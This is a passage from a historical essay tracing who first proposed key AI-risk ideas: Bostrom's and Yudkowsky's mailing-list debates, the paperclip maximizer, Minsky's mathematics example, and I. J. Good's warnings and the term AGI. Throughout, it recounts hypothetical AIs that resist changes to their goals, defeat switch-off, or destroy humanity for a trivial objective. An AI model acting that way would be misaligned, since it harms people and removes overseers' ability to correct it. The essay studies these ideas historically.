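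However, when Bostrom replied to Hanson, members of the list were already discussing how to keep an AI from harming people, and Clemmensen expected disaster much sooner than Bostrom did. No earlier document shows Bostrom afraid of AI, and in "Requiem" he is unconcerned about its arrival. The most likely explanation is that he was already sceptical by temperament and interested in AI when he joined the list, and came to fear AI while arguing with its members. A letter or student essay from before 1996 could easily change this conclusion.

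He also accurately remembered what he had thought of the other members. On the radio he said that the lists were loud and full of amateurs, and that he had wanted serious research instead. On 19 August 1996, he complained that people were making very strong claims without even a first degree in the subject. (He seems to have written the reply as well, telling "Niklas" that this was not an academic journal.) In October 1997, he announced a website meant to make the subject academically respectable (Bostrom 1997, *Foundations of Transhumanism*). His memory of these attitudes was still good more than twenty years later, which is a modest reason to believe him about the years just before this period.

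### From predicting goals to choosing them

In his message of 4 September 1996, Bostrom suggested three reasons why the first superhuman AI might be bad:

- Its programmers might make a mistake.
- A bad group might build it for military or commercial purposes, and would then be powerful enough to put the same values into later machines.
- All sufficiently intelligent beings might come to agree that getting rid of humans was for the best, in which case, he wondered, "we should perhaps let it happen?"

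That December, Yudkowsky was still sure that superhuman minds would be ethical. Bostrom already thought an AI's values could go wrong in three ways, two of which depended on what its makers put into it. But he was trying to work out whether Hanson's police would succeed, and he did not propose a method for giving an AI better values.

Bostrom took a similar approach in January 1997. In *Superintelligences' motivation* (Bostrom, 1997), he asked readers to imagine a superintelligence with full control over its own machinery. It could choose what to want, so its second-order desires, or desires about what to desire, would determine its ordinary ones. Bostrom concluded that anyone who wanted to predict the distant future should study the limits set by physics and the higher-order desires of whoever has the most power when this technology arrives. He presented this conclusion as a way to make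 forecasts, though a reader could turn it into a reason to make sure that the first superintelligence has good desires.

Bostrom's early papers were mostly about forecasting too. His April 1997 proposal for a predictive philosophy discusses a 1996 book by the philosopher John Leslie and the Doomsday argument, which uses probability theory to estimate how long humanity will last. Leslie was a source of worries about extinction from outside the mailing list. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the expected growth of computer hardware, and argued that superhuman AI would probably arrive in the first third of the 21st century.

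Khatchadourian quotes from Bostrom's first paper on superintelligence, which is almost certainly that one. Bostrom wrote that if nobody could guarantee that such machines would never harm people, "then they will probably be created nevertheless". He had seen that safety might be impossible to guarantee, and he was predicting what people would do about it. The paper carries a 1997 copyright date, but he revised it in October 1998, so the line about guarantees may date from then.

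By August 1998 Bostrom was calling for discussion of superintelligence. In a draft entry for the transhumanists' *FAQ*, he wrote that scientists, philosophers, military strategists, legislators and others would have to pool their insights to deal with what might be "the most important task the human species will ever face". But in the same entry he described how transhumanists hoped to become superintelligences themselves. He was also drafting statements of principle for the movement. In *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*, he wrote that it would be tragic if intelligent life died out in a disaster or war involving advanced technologies, but he did not single out AI in that sentence. He thanked a dozen people for their comments, so the wording may not be entirely his.

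Two years later, in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) told philosophers that they ought to start thinking about the ethics and policy of machine intelligence. In 2002 he published *Existential Risks*, about dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. One of them is a superintelligence whose makers mistakenly give it goals that lead it to destroy us. By then he had fully developed the second belief, which no longer depended on the machine being malicious, as it had in his argument of September 1996.

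The third belief was in print by 2003, in the short paper where Bostrom used his example of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclip factories. He argued there that designers should give a superintelligence friendly goals from the start. The list of publications on his website now describes the paper as "Some cursory notes; not very in-depth". Yudkowsky had published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, and the two men had been writing to the same mailing list since 1996. The documents therefore do not support the idea that Bostrom came to this belief alone, and he did not claim in the radio talk that he had.

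### How one chapter became a book

Bostrom has also described how he came to write *Superintelligence*. On the radio he said that the book took six years of intense work. He had planned a book about existential risks in general, with one chapter on AI, but that chapter kept growing, as if a book were "trying to get itself written", and he eventually dropped the rest. Khatchadourian adds that Bostrom had sketched chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology before he pasted the AI chapter into a new file.

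The accounts disagree about when this happened. The book came out in 2014 after six years of work, which puts its start at about 2008. Khatchadourian says Bostrom was struggling with the broader book in February 2009, when AI researchers met at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term effects of their work. Ough says Bostrom started it in the early 2010s, when advances in machine learning were leading people at his institute to pay more attention to AI.

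The date matters because neural networks had their breakthrough in image recognition in 2012. If the AI chapter was already taking over in 2009 or 2010, that breakthrough can't have been the reason, and Bostrom must have been responding mainly to the arguments. If he started in 2011 or 2012, recent progress is a more natural explanation. Bostrom's own rough figure of six years favours the earlier date.

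His publications offer a rough check. In 2008 he and Milan Ćirković published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that covers asteroids, nuclear war, biological weapons, nanotechnology and AI. His own book on the same subjects would have been an obvious next project. The *Curriculum Vitae* then lists ten journal papers from 2008 to 2011, none of them mainly about AI, and three from 2012, all about AI. One is about how to control an AI that only answers questions, and another is about what goals a superintelligence would be likely to have. Journals can take a year or more to publish a paper, so he had probably turned most of his attention to AI by 2010 or 2011.

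This fits a chapter that grew slowly out of a broader book, but it also fits a book that was about AI from the beginning, if Bostrom spent the first few years writing it without publishing the results separately. An outline of the original book, or notes from a 2008 or 2009 talk in which he described it, would show which is right, but neither has turned up. Archived copies of his website from those years would be a good place to look. Bostrom may still have the file into which he pasted the chapter, and its creation date would be better evidence than anyone's memory.

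Ten years before he started the book, Bostrom had already described superintelligence as perhaps the most important task humanity would ever face, although the story of the growing chapter can suggest that he began to take AI seriously only while writing it. According to Khatchadourian, many of the other dangers came to seem less compelling during the writing.

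## Who gave whom which idea, when the founders' memories differ?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote to the same mailing list for years before either was well known, so each had many chances to pick up an idea from the other and later forget where it came from. Both now have a claim to having originated the example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips and the proposal that designers should give AI goals that are good for people. People usually credit Marvin Minsky with a related example, in which an AI destroys humanity to finish a mathematics problem.

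### The paperclip maximizer

A paperclip maximizer is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it is clever enough to use the whole planet to do so. Most people know the example as Bostrom's, and Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* says he described it in 2003.

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used paperclips as an example twice in six pages. He first said that artificial minds need not have human motives, so a superintelligence could have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making paperclips, and resist any attempt to change it. In the second example, well-meaning programmers make "a big mistake" in designing an AI's goals, and the AI turns the Earth, then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

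Bostrom presented the paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August 2003, and it was on his website by 5 August. But Yudkowsky had already mentioned paperclips on the Extropians list on 11 March that year, apparently in reply to someone who expected future AIs to have admirable qualities. He wrote that he would be less disturbed if he thought hostile AIs would have any of those qualities, apart from "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He did not explain the example or say that it was new.

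Yudkowsky's message is the earliest known public mention, by almost five months. Conference papers are usually due months in advance, though, so Bostrom could have written his before March. Two small signs suggest that he had not written it long before. His reference list dates *Creating Friendly AI* to 2003, although it came out in 2001, which suggests that he was still working on the list in 2003. His 2002 paper on existential risks also used a different example, in which an AI told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculating device, although he may already have thought of paperclips by then.

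In a podcast interview that MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), Harris asked whether the paperclip example originated with Bostrom. "As far as I know, it's me," Yudkowsky answered, and then, "It could still be Bostrom." He said he had asked somebody whether they remembered who it was, and that person had searched the archive of the mailing list where the idea "plausibly originated". If it did originate there, Yudkowsky said, he was the first to say "paperclips".

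This claim is mostly an inference from somebody else's search, so it is about as reliable as that search. Yudkowsky stated the condition it depends on, but people who quote only the first sentence make the claim sound like a memory of inventing the example.

In February 2023 he offered $200 for his original message, which he expected to be on the Extropians list or SL4. Nobody seems to have collected the money. One reader later had the AI model Claude search both archives, and it found no mention of paperclips before 11 March 2003. But it also wrongly dated the earliest discussion on SL4 to June 2004. Yudkowsky was already arguing there about "a paperclip optimization process" on 15 February 2004, in a conversation that had started earlier. Since the search missed these messages, it could have missed others. The archives also don't record what the two men said to each other in private.

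It would be a large coincidence if Yudkowsky and Bostrom had thought of the paperclip example separately. Many people could independently imagine an AI with a pointless goal, but they could choose buttons, bricks or teaspoons. Bostrom and Yudkowsky chose the same object in the same year, and they knew each other's work. Some readers think they did come up with it separately, because they used paperclips to make different points.

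A rough calculation shows how much the shared object matters. The numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that before noticing the paperclips, a historian thinks it four times as likely that each man made up his own example as that they had a common source, such as a conversation or a message. With a common source, the objects would match. If the two men chose separately, suppose they had a 1 in 50 chance of choosing the same thing. The odds in favour of a common source are then

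(1 ÷ 4) × 50 = 12.5

or 12.5 to 1, a probability of about 93%. Paperclips may have been a more obvious choice than this allows, since they are cheap, familiar and useless in large numbers, and Microsoft's animated paperclip had made them a joke among computer users. If the chance of a match was 1 in 10, the odds fall to 2.5 to 1, or 71%.

The evidence fairly strongly favours shared discussion over independent invention, but it is much weaker on which man had the idea first. Bostrom cited Yudkowsky twice in the 2003 paper, for the goal of "friendliness" and for an experiment on whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement, but he cited nobody for paperclips. He clearly had no objection to crediting Yudkowsky, so he may have believed the example was his own, or thought it too slight to need a source. Either man could also have forgotten hearing it from the other, as people in experiments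 on cryptomnesia do. The dates slightly favour Yudkowsky.

### What the paperclips were meant to teach

In the 2018 interview, Yudkowsky also complained that people had distorted the example in retelling it. In the popular version, somebody puts an AI in charge of a paperclip factory and it takes over the universe. He thought nobody working on advanced AI would be foolish enough to tell it to make paperclips. As he remembered it, he had originally said that an AI might end up with "a randomly rolled utility function", meaning an arbitrary rule for scoring outcomes, and that a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip might happen to score highest. In his version, the designers want something else but fail to give the AI that goal.

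AI researchers now have names for the two kinds of failure, though neither name was in use in 2003. An outer alignment failure is when the designers give an AI the wrong goal, and an inner alignment failure is when they give it one goal but its training or internal workings leave it with another.

Editors of the wiki on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, have rewritten the history of the paperclip maximizer to fit his account. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* at first said "First described by Bostrom (2003)". A later revision attributed the idea to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom around 2003. It also changed the paperclips to "squiggles" and added a note that "the originally intended lesson" was about inner alignment. Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* shows these edits and then a third version, in which Yudkowsky first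 mentioned the idea on the Extropians list.

A dated message supports the third version of the origin line, if "first" means the first anyone has found. No known document records the conversations in the second version, although they may well have happened. The editors also corrected their note about the lesson to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" what it was. This is better because it shows readers that the claim is a later recollection, not a fact about 2003.

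The dated texts show how each man used the example over time.

| Date | Who and where | How the AI comes to want paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2003 | Yudkowsky, Extropians list | He does not say |
| August 2003 | Bostrom, conference paper | Programmers make "a big mistake" in its goal system |
| 15 February 2004 | Yudkowsky, SL4 | Somebody builds it that way |
| 29 December 2004 | Yudkowsky, SL4 | It is the likely result if nobody solves the problem of Friendly AI first |
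| 2018 | Yudkowsky, interview | Its goal is in effect random, and tiny paperclip shapes happen to satisfy it best |

The March 2003 sentence doesn't mention molecules or random goals, and "manufacturing" suggests ordinary paperclips. Its wording does not support what Yudkowsky remembered, but it fits his memory of the argument much better. In 2018 he recalled answering someone who had asked what right we have to constrain minds smarter than ours, since whatever they create will be worthwhile. The 2003 remark, that hostile AIs would have none of the qualities someone admires, is a natural reply to that. Elsewhere in the 2003 thread he gave a real example, a theoretical AI design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which he called "superhumanly effectual, unalterably hostile, and nonsentient". He may have remembered the argument correctly and added the molecules later, or he may have had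 an earlier message in mind, as he believed when he offered the reward.

Yudkowsky's messages from 2004 are more helpful. In February, the list member Keith Henson suggested that the AI might start to think about what paperclips are for and move on to report covers. Yudkowsky asked why that would matter to a mind that wanted only paperclips, and added that if you want anything else, you should not build such a mind. This is close to the simple lesson he later called a distortion.

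In December a contributor named Justin Corwin was looking for an honest way to tell investors what AI was likely to do for them. Yudkowsky replied, "Turn the solar system into paperclips." He was describing what would happen if someone built a self-improving AI before anyone had worked out how to make it friendly. Nobody in this scenario asks for paperclips. So within two years of the first known mention of the example, Yudkowsky was using it to teach roughly the lesson he later claimed for it, though he also used it to teach other lessons.

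Bostrom's paper does not fit the contrast on the wiki either. He wrote that a mistake in designing the goal system "could result" in an AI whose top goal is paperclips. He did not say that the programmers had asked for paperclips, and a well-meaning team would be unlikely to. In his next example, an AI creates a false utopia, which looks good to us now but lacks something essential. In that case, the designers might get what they asked for. Little that Bostrom or Yudkowsky wrote at the time supports the idea that Bostrom misread a subtler example by Yudkowsky. In 2003 they both needed an obviously worthless goal, and neither said much about how an AI would come to have it.

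### Goals that are good for people

Readers of LessWrong have reported that Yudkowsky credits Bostrom with thinking of Friendly AI first, but no statement by Yudkowsky himself has turned up. If he made one, it would be good evidence, because he would be giving up credit for the idea he was best known for. But people can be wrong even when what they say goes against their own interest, as Bohr was. In this case the Extropians archive is better evidence than Yudkowsky's statement would be.

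On 4 December 1998, Bostrom replied to Yudkowsky and rejected the view that the right thing to do was to bring about the singularity no matter what. He said we should postpone it by a year if that would greatly improve everyone's chances of surviving it. Yudkowsky answered three hours later that if human survival was objectively right, the superintelligences (SIs) would see that for themselves. He asked, "Why not leave the moral obligations to the SIs" rather than impose human guesses on them?

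Bostrom replied that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral". He thought a sufficiently intelligent being should be able to recognise what is good, but whether it acts on this depends on what it wants. He concluded that we should build strong moral drives into superintelligences and link them to a moral system that places great value on human survival.

On 6 December, Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He wanted to program an AI to look for correct answers rather than hold a particular set of them. He argued that the programmers' mistakes will tend to cancel out if the AI is searching for the truth, but if it has fixed values, they may build up as it grows more intelligent, with unpredictable results. He asked Bostrom to define "human", and described people forced by an overly rigid definition to live for ever, forbidden to change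 themselves even to relieve their boredom. He saw a 1% chance that fixed values could lead to paradise where the alternative was extermination. He compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop or steer.

The next day, Bostrom (1998) proposed that people define a moral system that values their own survival and their gradual development into something more than human, then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. He admitted that a mistake might be fatal, but thought safeguards could make the nightmares less likely, such as a clause that let people overrule the other rules by democratic vote. As for the truck, he wanted to climb into the driver's seat while it was still moving slowly. He hoped to write a paper about controlling a superintelligence over Christmas, but no such paper seems to have appeared.

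This exchange changes the order of events that the publications suggest. Bostrom had argued for friendly goals on the mailing list in 1998, when Yudkowsky thought the idea was a terrible mistake. Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, and Bostrom cited him in a 2003 paper on friendly goals. A historian who had only the two publications would conclude that Bostrom got the idea from Yudkowsky, but the citation shows only that Bostrom had read Yudkowsky's treatment of the subject and was using his word for it.

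They went on arguing into 1999. In February Bostrom told the list that he wanted AIs to have fundamental values that included respect for human rights. Understanding human morality would not be enough, he wrote, because "the will must also be there". (For household robots, which would be too simple to apply such values reliably, he suggested cruder instincts against harming people.) Yudkowsky replied that posthumans would find their own goals whatever they started with, and said he had derived this formally. The next day he added that he could write an AI with no initial goals at all, so it was simpler to leave them out. Bostrom answered that this made no sense, because intelligent behaviour is purposeful and anything that behaves intelligently must therefore have goals.

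Two ideas that Bostrom raised that winter reappear in his 2003 paper. On 28 February 1999, he proposed giving a superintelligence the desire to interpret its values as its creators had intended them. In the paper, he suggested that we could use a superintelligence to work out what we really meant by a request. On 1 March 1999, he argued to Yudkowsky that nobody rationally decides to change their most basic values, since they would have to judge the change by those same values. Yudkowsky objected that people do it whenever they change religion. Bostrom repeats his argument in the paper, where he says that an AI whose goal is X has no reason to turn itself into one that wants Y. He also allows for something like Yudkowsky's objection by conceding that humans may have no clear top goal and that the reasoning need not apply to them.

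The evidence that Bostrom proposed designing machines not to harm people before Yudkowsky did is very strong. Bostrom's messages are dated, he stated the proposal in detail, and Yudkowsky rejected it in writing. Others had the idea before either man. Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots laws against harming humans in the 1940s, and members of the Extropians list were discussing how to keep an AI from doing harm in 1996.

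### Did Bostrom change Yudkowsky's mind?

It is harder to show that Bostrom's argument was a reason for Yudkowsky's later change of course. Yudkowsky had a fallback morality for AI by September 2000, and he later traced it to a doubt of his own, that people might prefer to stay alive even if life were meaningless.

Bostrom had told Yudkowsky nearly the same thing in December 1998. He wrote that even if favouring human survival were slightly immoral, we should do it "simply because we want to survive". He then gave an argument he thought should appeal to Yudkowsky on Yudkowsky's own terms. Human life might turn out to have great moral value, so protecting it would be "a wise moral insurance policy". Yudkowsky's fallback of 2000 was also insurance against being wrong about morality, but it covered the case where nothing has value, while Bostrom's covered the case where human life has great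 value.

Yudkowsky could easily have rejected this argument at first and found it persuasive 21 months later without remembering who had made it. But not wanting to die is a common preference, and he could have thought of it himself. Several other list members were also pressing him about the goals of AI in 2000, so Bostrom was at most one of several influences.

Yudkowsky did mention these critics once, in his December 2004 message. He asked whether he would have been so wrong about the benevolence of superintelligences "if people on the Extropians list hadn't bugged me about it", and answered that he would have. He blamed his childhood arguments about intelligence with his parents and others. He blamed those arguments again in 2008, but left out the people on the list. He did not say in either account that the list members had been right before he was, or name Bostrom among them.

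Bostrom proposed the aim first, and he more likely than not had some influence on Yudkowsky, who spent days arguing against the proposal and then adopted a version of it within two years. That version also contained much of Yudkowsky's own thinking. When he rejected the proposal in 1998, he objected that nobody could define "human" well enough or foresee what a fixed value would lead to. These problems were among the best reasons to think the aim would be hard to achieve, and they were later among the main difficulties he faced when he tried to build Friendly AI. In 2018 he still described the problem as the technical difficulty of getting an AI to have a particular set of goals and keep them.

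Even small details passed between Yudkowsky and Bostrom, or at least around the mailing list. In September 1998 Yudkowsky said that superhuman minds might take us apart for spare atoms. The following March, during a discussion of Yudkowsky's plans, the list member Billy Brown said he could not imagine a superintelligence caring about its supply of atoms. Bostrom answered that if having our atoms made it even slightly better off, we could all be dead, unless somebody had made sure it was ethical. Yudkowsky had raised the possibility first but was willing to accept it, whereas Bostrom treated it as a reason to take precautions.

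### The charge against *Superintelligence*

Some readers have accused Bostrom of presenting Yudkowsky's ideas under Oxford's name in *Superintelligence*. The messages of 1998 and 1999 are good evidence against the broad form of this charge. One of the book's central claims is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. Bostrom was defending an early form of it against Yudkowsky in 1998, when he wrote that he saw no threshold of intelligence above which a being could no longer be bad. In the 2018 interview, Yudkowsky said he thought Bostrom had named the thesis, and complained mildly about the word.

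A narrower form of the charge is better supported. Readers who know Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson about how fast AI would improve have recognised terms and arguments from it in the book's chapter on the speed of an intelligence explosion. One of them had assumed that Bostrom invented the terms. When a famous book makes ideas from a blog debate respectable, readers can credit them to the book's author even if he cites everything properly. Bostrom did credit Yudkowsky by name in the book for "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer.

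Citations can't show which ideas came from Bostrom and which from Yudkowsky when the two developed them over sixteen years of reading each other. Before the book came out, they also wrote a chapter together, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which covers the safety of AI at and above human level. Most of the arguments they share from this period are better described as coming from shared discussion than from one influencing the other. The exceptions are the few arguments that one of them can be shown to have stated while the other still disagreed.

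### Minsky's mathematics problem

In October 2000, Brian Atkins told the Extropians list that people like Marvin Minsky were thinking about the dangers of AI. He said Minsky had attended a recent gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, and had heard Yudkowsky's talk on friendly AI there.

Yudkowsky replied on 24 October that Minsky had not got very far. He reported Minsky's remark as "something along the line of" this: if you ask an AI to solve the Goldbach conjecture, it might wipe us all out to stop us from interfering with the solution. (The conjecture says that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.) Yudkowsky wrote that if Minsky had learned anything from the talk, it did not show, and added, "I've written him off unless something new pops up."

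This is unusually good testimony about a conversation. Yudkowsky wrote it down soon afterwards and said that the wording was approximate. His contempt for the remark makes his account more credible, because he had no reason to invent it and did not want credit for the idea, which he attributed to an eminent scientist.

The following year, though, Yudkowsky used a very similar example in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, replacing the Goldbach conjecture with the Riemann hypothesis, another famous statement about prime numbers. In his version, the AI destroys humanity to use the solar system's matter for computing. Bostrom's 2002 example of the mathematical problem follows the same pattern, and he referred readers to Yudkowsky for more on the subject. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, instead attributes the Riemann hypothesis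 example to Minsky, with an AI that takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers.

The textbook therefore attributes to Minsky the problem and motive that appear in Yudkowsky's book, not the ones Yudkowsky heard from Minsky. The change of problem means little, because anyone retelling the story could swap one famous conjecture for another. The change of motive is more interesting, because an AI that kills people who might interfere is protecting its work, while one that kills them for raw materials might do so even if they were no threat.

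Minsky may have told the story more than once, with different details, and Russell or Norvig may have heard another version. Or somebody may have remembered that Minsky had an example about mathematics and attached his name to the version in circulation. A dated statement of the Riemann version by Minsky himself would settle it, but nobody has produced one. For now, the evidence supports crediting Minsky with an example of this kind by October 2000, though the details in the textbook could have been added later.

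Yudkowsky knew of the general problem before he heard Minsky's example of it. Seven months earlier, in an argument with a list member called den Otter, he had discussed an AI whose subgoal interferes with its supergoal, meaning that the AI pursues a step towards its main goal in a way that damages that goal. He called this a mistake that even simple planning programs could avoid. When he heard Minsky's example, he took it for the same mistake.

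He probably misunderstood it. Wiping out humanity for the sake of a proof is a planning mistake only if the AI wanted the proof to please or help people. If it wants nothing except the proof, killing everyone who might interrupt it is a good plan. In 2004 Yudkowsky himself explained to Keith Henson that a mind that only wants paperclips has no reason to ask what they are for. The same is true of a mind that only wants a proof.

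Judging by the dates, Minsky's remark was probably the source of the mathematical example in *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky heard one version, wrote it down, and published another within a year. He could have invented the example independently, since solving a hard problem is an obvious thing to ask of a superhuman AI, but it would be odd for him to think of it unaided so soon after hearing it. Minsky may also have had some part in the paperclip maximizer, which is his example with a more trivial goal, but the evidence for that is much weaker. The first known paperclip example appeared more than two years after his remark, and by then both Yudkowsky and Bostrom had written about an AI that destroys the world for the sake of a trivial task.

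## Are the accounts of Good, Legg and Russell better documented?

Minsky's remark about the Goldbach conjecture survives because Yudkowsky complained about it on a mailing list. Mainstream scientists usually leave other records, such as dated papers, archived letters and successive editions of a textbook. I. J. Good, Shane Legg and Stuart Russell all built careers in mainstream science, so their accounts ought to be easier to check.

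### Good's correction

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In 1998 Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction".

Barrat reports this in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*. The IEEE Computer Society was giving Good an award and asked him for a biography as part of his acceptance speech. Good wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. After Good died in 2009, Barrat went to Virginia to talk to Good's friends. Leslie Pendleton, Good's former assistant, remembered that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. By the end of the visit she had recalled the occasion and given Barrat a copy of the biography.

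Good submitted the biography, so somebody at the society presumably received it, though Barrat thought that probably only Pendleton had known it existed. Chessprogramming wiki's *Jack Good* quotes excerpts from his acceptance speech for the award, about chess machines and circuits in the brain. The excerpts don't include the remark about extinction, and it is unclear how much the speech and the biography overlap. No full text of the biography seems to have been in print when Barrat wrote, so anyone who repeats the remark is relying on the few sentences he chose.

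Barrat gets some small facts wrong. He gives Good's year of birth as 1915 instead of 1916, and puts him in Hut 18 at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, when Good said he had worked in Hut 8. But copying out a passage is easier than retelling a life, and readers can check part of the passage he copied because it includes two sentences from the 1965 paper. Both match the original apart from a hyphen.

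The second of these is "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image". In 1965 Good used it to end a summary of how the first ultraintelligent machine might work. He expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuits, so he probably meant that it would resemble a human brain. In Barrat's book the line comes just after Good compares people to lemmings, and there it sounds like a gloomy thought from late in his life.

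Good was giving his opinion in 1998 and the biography recorded it at the time, so the passage depends little on memory. Only his hint that the Cold War explains the original sentence is retrospective.

Good had written about the danger long before the correction, though Barrat calls it a "U-turn". Muehlhauser's timeline quotes several of Good's earlier warnings. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good also proposed an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines.

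| Year | What Good wrote about machines cleverer than people |
|---|---|
| 1959 | They could lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race"; the important thing is to give them the aim of serving people |
| 1965 | Our survival depends on building one soon; it is the last invention we need make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell us how to control it |
| 1970 | Switching off the power may not work, because the machine could choose its own operators and later replace them with robots |
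| 1998 | Because of international competition, "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over" |

Good had therefore considered human extinction in print almost forty years before he wrote the biography. By 1998 he thought it more likely, for a reason that does not appear in the earlier passages. A reader who knows only the opening sentence and its correction would think Good discovered the danger in old age. Readers of Yudkowsky's 2008 essays can make a similar mistake about him.

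Good could also write about extinction as calmly as the young Yudkowsky did. In 1970 he imagined that unconscious machines might outlive us in a "zombie world". He gave such a world a value of zero and preferred it to many human societies, whose value he considered negative because most of their people had lived in misery.

Good's 1959 suggestion makes him a precursor of Bostrom, who told Yudkowsky in 1998 that people should give superintelligences good goals, but it does not show that Bostrom had read Good.

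Virginia Tech, where Good had taught, reissued the 1965 paper's opening summary in 2005 without changing the sentence about survival. Universities normally reprint old papers unaltered, so this isn't evidence that he had changed his mind again.

### Where Good got the idea

Banks recorded an interview with Good in December 1993 and published it as *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (1996). Good told him that two things had provoked the 1965 paper. One was the Perceptron, an early neural network by Frank Rosenblatt, which Good had evaluated for IBM. The other was a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb about how groups of brain cells work together.

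Documents from the time support both statements. In his 1965 summary, Good described his theory of the brain as a modification of Hebb's. The earliest description of the explosion in Muehlhauser's timeline comes from Good's 1959 text "Speculations on perceptrons and other automata". In his CV, Good (2004) dated the work for IBM to 1958/59, so he was writing about perceptrons at about the time he evaluated one.

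Barrat tells the story in a different order. He says that IBM approached Good in 1960 and that the intelligence explosion was "born" with the talks Good gave two years later. He also suggests that Good may have been thinking about the Cuban missile crisis and the assassination of President Kennedy. These events can't have led Good to the idea of the explosion, because he had described it in 1959. They could have influenced the sentence about survival, but the assassination probably came too late, since Good dated his first draft to April 1963. Barrat presents these events only as possible influences, but a later writer could easily repeat them as fact.

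Good had talked about intelligent machines long before he saw the Perceptron. He told Banks that he and Alan Turing had discussed machine intelligence and automatic chess at Bletchley Park. He arrived there on 27 May 1941, a date he remembered because the German battleship *Bismarck* sank that day. No wartime record of these talks has turned up, but the two men probably wouldn't have kept notes on them.

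The closest documents are letters between Good and Turing from 1948. The Turing Archive's *AMT/D/7* contains six, written from July to September, about the number of neurons in the brain. The September letters also mention chess-playing machines. In his 1998 speech, Good said that he had written to Turing on 16 September and 3 October 1948 about circuits that might help a brain to notice analogies. The archive has letters from both dates. In a reply on 18 September, which the archive's *AMT/K/1/77* summarises, Turing discussed "thinking in analogies" and a chess machine he had designed with a colleague. Good's account is therefore accurate, but it is not a memory independent of the letters, because he owned the originals and had given the archive photocopies in 1979.

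Good also said in the speech that he and Turing had discussed chess machines in 1941. The excerpt doesn't make clear whether he had mentioned that conversation in the 1948 letter or was adding it from memory in 1998. A mention in the letter would be much better evidence, because he would have been recalling the conversation after seven years rather than 57, and to Turing, the one person who could correct him. A historian could find out by reading the letter.

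Some of the records come from sources other than Good. The Turing Archive holds copies that Turing's mother made of some of the 1948 letters, and the catalogue describes them as partly about machine intelligence. Good also wrote to her in late 1956, when she asked for recollections of her son (Turing Archive, *AMT/D/9*). Those letters are a promising place to look for an earlier account of the wartime talks, although Good could not have told her about the codebreaking.

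Secrecy makes Good's early silence hard to interpret. The historian Ceruzzi (2022) wrote to a mailing list that Good's 1970 paper was the first public discussion of Colossus, the codebreaking computer, and that people did not then know Good had worked at Bletchley. If Good had wanted in 1965 to credit conversations at Bletchley, he would have had to be vague about where they took place.

Turing might also have given Good the idea of runaway improvement, since Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip us. The idea does not appear in the descriptions of the 1948 letters. Good was also unusually careful about credit. He told Banks about several people who had published his statistical ideas before him, including a meteorologist who published a way to reward honest forecasts a year before he did. If Good had thought runaway improvement was Turing's idea, he would probably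 have said so. But Banks did not ask him where the idea came from, and Good could have forgotten.

Another of Good's wartime stories shows how hard such conversations are to confirm. Good remembered "with great clarity" telling the statistician George Barnard about a method that Turing used, and learning that Barnard was already using something similar. He remembered standing by a table, and that a third person had gone downstairs. Barnard had forgotten the conversation. This doesn't contradict Good's account, but the vivid details do little to confirm it.

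### "Artificial general intelligence"

Shane Legg, a New Zealand computer scientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, is usually credited with naming artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term means AI with broad abilities like a person's, rather than a program that does one task.

Legg's former employer, Goertzel, gives the fullest account in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. In "2002 or so", Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", a title Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but found nothing better. He told much the same story in the AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, where he dated the start of the work to about 2001 or 2002.

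Goertzel's testimony is good evidence because he credits Legg with the term, even though he noted that he had started to use it more widely and his interviewer said that people often call him its creator. His memory for dates is less reliable. In both accounts he says the book came out in 2005, but Springer dates it to 2007. Legg has also said that he suggested the name. Peter Voss, who wrote a chapter for the book, says that he, Legg and Goertzel came up with the term together. All three men could be sincere, because friends who discuss a title may later disagree about who said it first. Goertzel sent his request to several people, any of whom might still have the emails.

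Even if the emails confirm every detail, Legg was not the first to use the phrase. A few years later, somebody told Goertzel that the researcher Mark Gubrud had used it in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud, as quoted on AI Stack Exchange, defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can do any industrial or military job that would otherwise need human intelligence.

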